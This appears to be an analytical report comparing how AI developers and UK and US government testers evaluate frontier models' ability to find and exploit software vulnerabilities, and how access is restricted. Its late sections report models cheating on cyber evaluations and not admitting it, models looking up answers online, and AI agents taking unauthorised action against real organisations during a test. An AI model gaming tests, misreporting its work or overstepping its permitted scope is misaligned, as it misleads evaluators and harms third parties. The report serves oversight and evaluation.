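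The results from a larger sample were less favourable. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% of these as real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

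The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated severity much more often than the April sample had suggested. The two samples may contain different kinds of flaws, so the fall in agreement does not prove that the first figure was wrong, but the 89% is not a reliable estimate for the whole collection. Anthropic used the lower rate in May when it projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws from that scan.

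Mozilla's experience is easier to interpret because the company was checking its own product. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Fixes elsewhere came much more slowly. By 22 May, 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had been fixed, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

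### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic confirms in a footnote to the card that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, which would, if anything, have supported a release. The assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. The footnote does not mention the Frontier Compliance Framework, under which Anthropic assesses cyber offence.

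One of several reasons Anthropic has given for restricting Claude Mythos Preview is the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the primary motivations for the careful rollout. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were most concerned that, in internal tests, the model could turn flaws into forms of partial control and then combine these into complete attacks.

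Consistent with this account, Carlini and colleagues advised companies to start searching their own code with Opus 4.6, which had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. Anthropic was thus encouraging the public to use one model to find zero-days while withholding another that could also exploit them.

Anthropic also restricted the model to give defenders early access, so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that other developers would soon have similar models, some of which might reach people who would not use them safely. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could gain the advantage during the transition if developers release models carelessly.

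Anthropic also thought its safeguards were too weak. In May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

These reasons support each other, but they justify a restriction for different lengths of time. The argument about safeguards applies only until the safeguards work. The argument about timing weakens as defenders fix flaws and rivals release comparable models. The concern about exploits, taken alone, would rule out a general release for as long as the model can build them.

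### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work only. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay for use. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

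The vetting was the main safeguard. Anthropic's probes sorted risky requests into three categories: prohibited uses such as making computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. For Glasswing members, the probes only monitored requests and did not block any, because defenders have legitimate reasons to build exploits. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited category and most of the high-risk one. So even in April, the company considered finding vulnerabilities less dangerous than exploiting them.

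By late May, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than ten thousand. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Even if he is right, there is still a case for restricting the model, because that case rests more on its ability to exploit vulnerabilities than on its ability to find them. His complaint that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust is harder to dismiss, since outsiders could examine very few of the exploits when the company made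 its decision.

### From Fable 5 to Mythos 5.2

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes requests for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to existing Glasswing partners. SecurityBrief Asia reported that a few biology researchers would get Mythos 5 later, with the cyber safeguards left on, and that Anthropic would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help it detect complex attacks.

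Eighteen days before this release, Anthropic had written that no company had strong enough safeguards. At release, it called its own "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The company said more than 1,000 hours of outside and internal testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. It also said the safeguards would activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

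The change of position is plausible, because Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and may have finished testing them in those weeks. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is evidence that the safeguards work, though narrower methods may still succeed on a single kind of request. But Anthropic had not said in April or May what result would be good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met a standard it had already set or it chose one afterwards.

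In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, whose system card states most clearly which vulnerability searches the company allows. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code is not available, because attackers use such searches more.

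SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and that Anthropic blocks it from penetration testing and generating exploits. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at attacks partly to Anthropic's choice not to train it for them. If so, Anthropic limited the ability itself as well as access to it. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that Mythos Preview's skills emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training, so avoiding that training may only delay the ability.

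Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for its next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Fable 5.1 as the public version, with added safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different level of safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its trusted access programme to three tiers, through which security professionals can apply to use Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models with fewer blocks. Glasswing members moved into one of these tiers. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and invited cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2.

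Anthropic's conclusions about these models' cyber capabilities are mostly comparisons. For example, it ranks Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5. These comparisons can help a security team choose a model, but they do not show how good at exploitation a model has to be before Anthropic would withhold it, as it did Mythos Preview.

### Judgement without a threshold

The events of early 2026 give some support to Anthropic's reliance on judgement. Opus 4.6 had saturated the tests Anthropic had in February, so a threshold based on them would have stopped its release. A threshold set at finding many serious zero-days would have stopped it too. Yet Opus 4.6 could barely exploit the vulnerabilities it found, and it was useful to defenders. Judgement allowed Anthropic to treat Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differently, and to design a response that used Mythos Preview, the more dangerous model,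 to fix software. It also allowed the company to act quickly. Six weeks after first using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public.

A written threshold would still have required judgement. OpenAI had one and had to decide what "many" and "hardened" meant when it assessed Astra.

The objection is that the April decision doesn't bind Anthropic or anyone else. The policy doesn't require the company to restrict the next model with similar abilities, or to explain itself if it doesn't. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, the policy gave the chief executive and one other officer the final decision on releases. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that after all the internal reviews the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". The chief executive chose caution in April, but a different one, or the same one under more commercial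 pressure, could do the opposite without breaking any rule.

A company that weakens a written threshold has to change a public document, so people can notice and ask why, whereas outsiders may never know if it simply judges the next model more leniently. Anthropic might reply that a company can rewrite a formal policy whenever it likes, and it rewrote its own on 24 February, the day its staff began to use Mythos Preview. But people can still see that kind of change and question it.

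The April decision is good evidence that a developer can act on a danger its policy does not cover. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would do so again, especially now that other companies sell comparable models, so withholding one would protect fewer people. Anthropic could have turned its March post into a workable threshold by adding a test for the exploitation barrier and promising more than to "consider" safeguards.

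## What have Google and other developers reported about unknown vulnerabilities?

Google's AI systems have found zero-days. But when Google judged the cyber risk of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it relied on practice challenges in which the testers had planted the flaws or already knew about them. Meta and xAI have published tests of the same kind. Results on such tests don't establish whether a model can find a flaw that nobody knows about.

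### How Google's alert works

Google checks a model against its one cyber threshold, the Critical Capability Level (CCL), in two stages.

Before releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for abilities that would matter in the attacks it worries about. The results, along with experts' opinions, can trigger an alert, whose threshold Google DeepMind sets below the CCL. A later version of the same model gets a full assessment only if it has improved enough to undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

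Once a model triggers the alert, internal experts, and outside experts where needed, assess how close it is to the CCL and how to respond. Google then decides whether the model has reached the CCL. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that the company leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it labels the model as having reached it and adds safeguards accordingly.

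OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it passed three of the company's early tests. When a Gemini model triggers the alert, by contrast, Google runs harder tests before deciding anything.

### What Google tested in Gemini 3 Pro

Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

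Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 to find and exploit a flaw. A model that halves only that part cuts the total by 20%. A model that can't find flaws but halves all the other costs cuts the total by 30%. Under this approach, finding zero-days is one expense among several, so a model could become dangerous without finding any.

Google identified four key skills from the attacks: reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. It worked with an outside company to write 50 challenges that test them, 12 of which it classed as hard. Each covers a single difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Because Google expected these to become too easy for models, it also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. A model might have to explore a network, break into one machine, map what is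 beyond it and then break into another.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard single-step challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 using shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records, concluded that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and counted them. That score put the model over the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 full attacks, and Google ruled that it had not reached the CCL.

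None of these challenges required the model to search a real, current product for unknown flaws. Finding vulnerabilities is not one of the four skills, although a model may have to find one while solving a challenge. The test has no equivalent of OpenAI's VulnLMP or Irregular's FrontierCyber, so the verdict does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro could find zero-days.

The model had reasonable tools. It could run commands and Python programs and search the web, and its harness prompted it to plan and revise its plans. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt worked. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Failing all 13 challenges is therefore much stronger evidence of inability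 if the model had 200 attempts at each. Even 200 fresh attempts differ from one search lasting several days, in which a model can return to a promising lead.

### Did the full attacks test the right thing?

The CCL concerns uplift, but the 13 full attacks tested whether the model could carry out an entire attack by itself. A person who can plan an attack and move between its stages might gain a lot from a model that solves 11 of 12 difficult steps, even if the model never completes an attack alone.

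Google used to assess these two abilities separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, lists one cyber level for autonomy and another for uplift for an earlier Gemini model. Google tested autonomy mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, from undergraduate to professional level, and uplift with the key skills challenges. It has since dropped the capture-the-flag challenges because they added little to the key skills results, and its framework now has only the uplift level. However, Google still cited a failure of autonomy as its reason for keeping Gemini 3 Pro below that level.

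The verdict was still plausible. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), but had difficulty with hard ones. Google's security experts also reviewed the results before the decision. Their estimate of how much money the model would save an attacker would have been better evidence than the score of zero, because the CCL is about those savings. The report explains how Google studied attackers' costs but gives no figure for the model's effect on them.

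### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a commentary on Google's document, records that the model had stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor and again reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google published much less about how it reached this conclusion. thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run its framework's tests but provided only a quick summary.

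Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had now all triggered the alert. Because every new flagship model triggers it, the alert no longer distinguishes between them, and only the second stage can. Outsiders therefore need the second-stage scores most, but Google published only a one-paragraph verdict for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google changed how it released models with Gemini 4. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google released the first version, Argon, to trusted defenders on 1 October without cyber guardrails, through its trusted access programme, the Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that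 hospitals use worldwide.

The key skills challenges could not have produced a finding like the hospital flaw, because it came from software in real use. But a single success announced at a launch shows only that the model can sometimes find such flaws. To judge how often, readers would need to know how many programs Google had searched, how much help people gave, and whether the model built an exploit.

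Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyber risk at greater length than the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate parts on the CCL assessment, how Google drew out the model's full ability, and outside testing. It also covers how well the safeguards recognise dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. The part on chemical and biological weapons has a subsection on whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The cyber part has no such subsection, although a model that deliberately underperformed on cyber tests would look safer than it is.

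The restricted launch alone is not enough to determine whether Argon reached the CCL. Google can add safeguards before a model reaches that level, and did so for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

On 28 October Google announced a second version, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described as the company's strongest model. It too went first to defenders in the Fairwind Program. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" once it had collected feedback and improved the guardrails.

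Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in browser engines. OpenAI ran the same benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol for information only. Carbon's score shows that it can locate bugs in difficult code, but the benchmark gives the model hints about where to look and does not ask for an exploit.

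### Big Sleep

Google's best-known zero-day findings come from Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Google's cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro a year later did not mention Big Sleep, which had used an earlier, weaker Gemini model.

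### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Chinese developers

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses cybersecurity under the company's own framework, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation. xAI had tested an earlier model, Grok 4, with multiple-choice questions and with Cybench, the capture-the-flag set that Claude Mythos Preview later solved completely. Neither requires an unknown flaw. Grok 4.20 can work as a single agent or as several agents together. A fair test of whether it can find vulnerabilities would have to include the second mode, since searching different parts of a program in parallel is how Anthropic and OpenAI got their best results.

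Meta's 2025 framework set the most explicit standard for zero-days, but the tests Meta published for its Llama 3 models in 2024 were far easier. Meta asked the models to exploit flaws in small programs it had generated. This is useful because no model can have seen the programs before. But they are far smaller than a browser, and every one contains a flaw, so a model never has to determine whether a flaw exists.

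In August, the security company TrendAI (2026) listed the leading scores on CyberGym, a benchmark that uses known flaws. Microsoft's MDASH scored 91%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. MDASH is a complete system for finding vulnerabilities rather than a single model, so its score can't be used to place a Microsoft model at any level of the company's framework. TrendAI put its own system first, about six points ahead of MDASH, and said that roughly 30% of that system's successes used no language model. TrendAI has a product to promote, but the figures fit its explanation that the surrounding system matters more than the model. That explanation also implies that a developer who tests a model with basic tools may underestimate what customers can do with it.

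Sangfor, a Chinese security company, was second on that list at 93.2%. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese developer of AI models, has published a risk assessment with two stages similar to Google's, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. In July 2025, it reported that none of the Chinese and Western models it had tested had crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. That result concerned general attack ability and is too old to apply to current models.

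### When anyone can download the model

Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to its chosen partners, and Google could give Argon to defenders first, because both companies run the models on their own computers. Some developers, including Meta with Llama and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, have instead published their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, so the developer cannot see what people ask it, close an abuser's account or take the model back. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build.

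Trusted access therefore cannot work for an open-weight model. The developer can still avoid training the model in hacking, though Anthropic's experience suggests that hacking skills may emerge anyway as a model gets better at programming. Apart from that, the developer's only dependable safeguard is to keep the weights private.

A developer also has to test an open-weight model in the most dangerous form that others could give it. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy specifically to solve capture-the-flag challenges and concluded that even this copy did not reach its High threshold. The method is sound, but it covers only the training and tools available at the time. If someone later builds a much better system around an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people, whereas it could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model.

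Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker protection of a model's weights, including open release, even at the CCL, if Google judges that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks. When Google assesses the risk of an ordinary release, it may also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. A rival's open-weight model does not raise the CCL, but it could make Google more willing to release a Gemini model that had reached it.

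Open weights also help defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small but important program may never get into Fairwind or Project Glasswing, and a hospital may not want to send its code to an outside company. Both could search their own software with a downloaded model. Defenders benefit mostly from finding flaws and need much less help with exploits, so the case for open release is strongest for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which found hundreds of zero-days but could barely exploit them, and much weaker for one like Mythos Preview.

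## What do government testers measure, and do they set a threshold?

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test AI models, often before release. They measure how well a model carries out attacks, mostly on practice targets whose weaknesses the testers already know. Neither has published a level of hacking ability at which a model counts as too dangerous. They report what the model did, and the developer decides whether that crosses its own threshold.

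### The UK's narrow tasks

AISI's basic test is a set of 95 short capture-the-flag challenges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as reverse engineering, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed one reverse-engineering challenge in just over ten minutes, using $1.73 of computing, while a human expert would need about 12 hours.

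AISI sorts the challenges into four tiers, named for who could solve them: technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, an apprentice has less than a year's experience and an expert typically has more than ten years'. The tiers therefore measure how hard a task is for people, not how much harm a model could do with the skill.

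No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that in AISI's tests on expert tasks, the model succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

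These scores are less precise than they look. The 66.7% had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The 90.5% matches 19 of 21 tasks, which suggests that the expert tier is small and that one task can move the score by almost five points. Scores for the same model also differ between reports. In AISI's own evaluation of GPT-5.5, published around the start of May, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. By July, GPT-5.5's score was 85.0%. The tasks or the computing limits may have changed, so it is safest to compare only scores from the same report.

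### Simulated company networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The best known is The Last Ones, a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

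Two other ranges are Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and Doing Life. Doing Life has 23 steps and some added defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine, but AISI considers it about as difficult as The Last Ones overall. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish Doing Life, although it reached step 21 in three of ten attempts.

The table below gives the published results for expert tasks and The Last Ones. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figures for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

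| Model | Published in 2026 by | Expert tasks, average success | The Last Ones completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI, April | 73% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, 23 April | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, around 1 May, via Digital Watch | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, 9 July | 85.0% | 2 of 10 |
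| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 9 July | 95.0% | 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July, updated August | – | 1 of 10 |

These publications give three different results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and none explains why. AISI may have tested slightly different versions of the model or repeated the runs. The differences are also small enough to be chance. A model with a 20% chance of success on each run would complete one, two or three runs out of ten about 77% of the time. In all three results, GPT-5.5 sometimes finished the attack but usually failed.

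The two results for Mythos Preview matter more for safety frameworks. The rise from three successes to six could also be partly luck, but the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version, which had the same name, had never completed it. A developer that tests an early version and then keeps training the model may therefore publish a rating that is already out of date.

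AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these networks, and found that the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. In 2025, AISI also spent two weeks improving one model's harness (the tools and instructions around it), which raised the model's score on a set of practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Both findings suggest that attackers with more money or better tools could get better results from a model than AISI did.

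### Does any UK test measure the discovery of unknown flaws?

None of AISI's published scores measures how often a model finds zero-days in real products. In the narrow tasks, the model may have to discover a weakness, but the person who wrote the task knows it is there. The Last Ones is built around common problems such as unpatched software, careless settings and reused passwords. UK AISI and CAISI also list "an intentional attack path" as one difference between this network and real ones. A model can therefore complete all 32 steps without finding anything unknown to security researchers.

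Zero Energy, the simulated network in AISI's December test of GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to measuring whether a model can find unknown vulnerabilities. The designers planted no way in, so the model had to find a route they had not intended. But such a route can consist of weak settings and N-days (already known vulnerabilities), and the score counts successful break-ins, not new vulnerabilities.

The UK government has looked for unknown flaws in real software, but as a defensive exercise. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine public bodies worked with AISI specialists and used leading models to search the government's public code. They made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let attackers bypass logins, expose data or run their own code. Some were previously unknown, and others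 were already understood and covered by other protections. The computing cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

This is good evidence that models help people find real flaws cheaply, but poor evidence about any particular model, because each team built its own tools, some used conventional scanners first, and people checked the results. The Centre concluded that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose. It did not publish results for each model or say how many of the 407 were previously unknown. Finding flaws in a department's web services is also much easier than finding them in a current browser.

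In April, AISI said it would start tracking how well AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems. If it publishes those results for individual models, they would be the first official UK figures on the ability that many of the thresholds mention. For now, AISI's results are of little use for judging whether a model meets the zero-day condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold, but more useful for judging whether it can carry out a whole attack.

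Realistic tests also carry risks. For some evaluations, AISI allows internet access and switches off the developers' cyber filters to see what a capable attacker could get from the model. AISI later disclosed that its security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system on 28 July, during one of these evaluations. AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A test on real products with internet access would measure how well a model finds unknown flaws better than a closed simulation would, but it would make such accidents more likely.

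### How long a task can a model complete?

AISI also summarises progress with a single number, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed people on just over a third of the narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

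To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits a curve to the results of the best models over time:

*time horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)*

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

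The estimate of 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the results that AISI published with the eight-month estimate go back to early 2023. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound. The revision therefore does not mean that progress suddenly sped up over the winter. The shorter estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on general software tasks.

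Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI's tasks were becoming too short to measure them. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much computing the model could use.

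That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what AISI allows on its simulated networks. AISI keeps it low partly so that results stay comparable over time, and partly because the models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The figures for the newest models therefore reflect the test's limits as much as the models' own. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend.

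AISI does not base a capability threshold on time horizon, a single number that rises with a model's ability. It wrote in May that its evidence could not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". The number also combines many skills, so a model could have a long time horizon because it is excellent at reverse engineering, yet be unable to find new flaws in a browser.

### When models cheat

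A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI defines cheating as taking actions outside the scope of the task, and it reported in July that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

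CAISI, the US body, found a simpler version of the problem in the Cybench challenges. It read the records of 40 tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three of them, and its o3 model one, by looking up the answers online. Testers who read the records can discount such successes. Some attempts to cheat also fail, so a cheating rate of 14% does not mean that scores are 14% too high. But cheating could explain a small difference between two models' scores.

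### What the US centre does

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. It works with American developers to test their models before release, and it publishes assessments of leading Chinese models.

CAISI has a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities, which sounds closer to what the thresholds cover than AISI's tasks do. Little about it is public. In GPT-5.5's system card, OpenAI wrote only that the model did better than earlier GPT models on this benchmark and on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI gave no scores. It also did not say whether the vulnerabilities were already known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark measures finding zero-days or rediscovering old flaws.

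CAISI also had cybersecurity experts work with GPT-5.5 directly. They used the launch version and, when it refused a request, a version that refused less. The experts saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks including finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. In the automated tests, by contrast, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex had never done. Irregular's long attack scenarios showed a similar jump.

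Both findings could be right. The experts may have been judging how much the model helped someone who already knew what to do, while the automated tests measured what it could do alone. The experts' judgments would matter more for a threshold based on uplift to skilled attackers, and the automated tests would matter more for one that requires work "without human intervention". CAISI found real, previously unknown flaws during an earlier week with Claude Opus 4.6, but the public account mixed the two kinds of evidence.

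CAISI has published more about Chinese models. *Policy Pulse* reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 capture-the-flag challenges and judged it about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. AISI later estimated a gap of four to seven months for both that model and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

CAISI compares models that have taken different tests by using a method that accounts for the difficulty of each task, similar to one used in scoring exams. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. CAISI has not marked any point on the scale as dangerous.

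The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never managed to run arbitrary code. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models and provides no evidence about finding unknown flaws.

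### Who decides what is too dangerous?

AISI and CAISI leave decisions about thresholds to others. Their strongest conclusions describe the kind of target a model can attack. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks "with weak security posture" if someone directed it to and it already had access. AISI made similar judgments about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and made one jointly with CAISI about Kimi K3.

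The caveats determine how far a result counts towards a developer's threshold. In April, AISI wrote that its simulated networks lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling", and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Where OpenAI's thresholds cover whole attacks, they refer to "reasonably hardened" or "hardened" targets. Completing The Last Ones does not meet those requirements, although AISI has never said so in those terms.

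The thresholds AISI mentions are the developers' own. In the chemistry and biology chapter of its 2025 report, AISI said it assessed models against "labs' own risk thresholds". In 2024, it published a template that developers can use to argue that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI depends on companies for early access, which gives it a reason not to declare their models unsafe, though it has not given this as its reason.

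One practical argument against a fixed official threshold is that several models may soon pass it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. By August, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, as had Kimi K3, which Moonshot had planned to release for anyone to download. A government that had set its threshold at completing The Last Ones would soon have needed to act on all of these models or raise the threshold. Developers' thresholds have the same problem, and a company that rates its own model has a commercial interest in the result, whereas an official threshold would at least apply to every company equally.

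Government test results have had little visible influence so far on decisions about whether models reach the risk thresholds. OpenAI published AISI's and CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 but based its decision about the Critical threshold mainly on its own test, VulnLMP. OpenAI reported no government results in the cyber capability section of GPT-6 Astra's system card, and AISI did not publish a score for the model's hacking ability until December. Governments may have advised the company privately.

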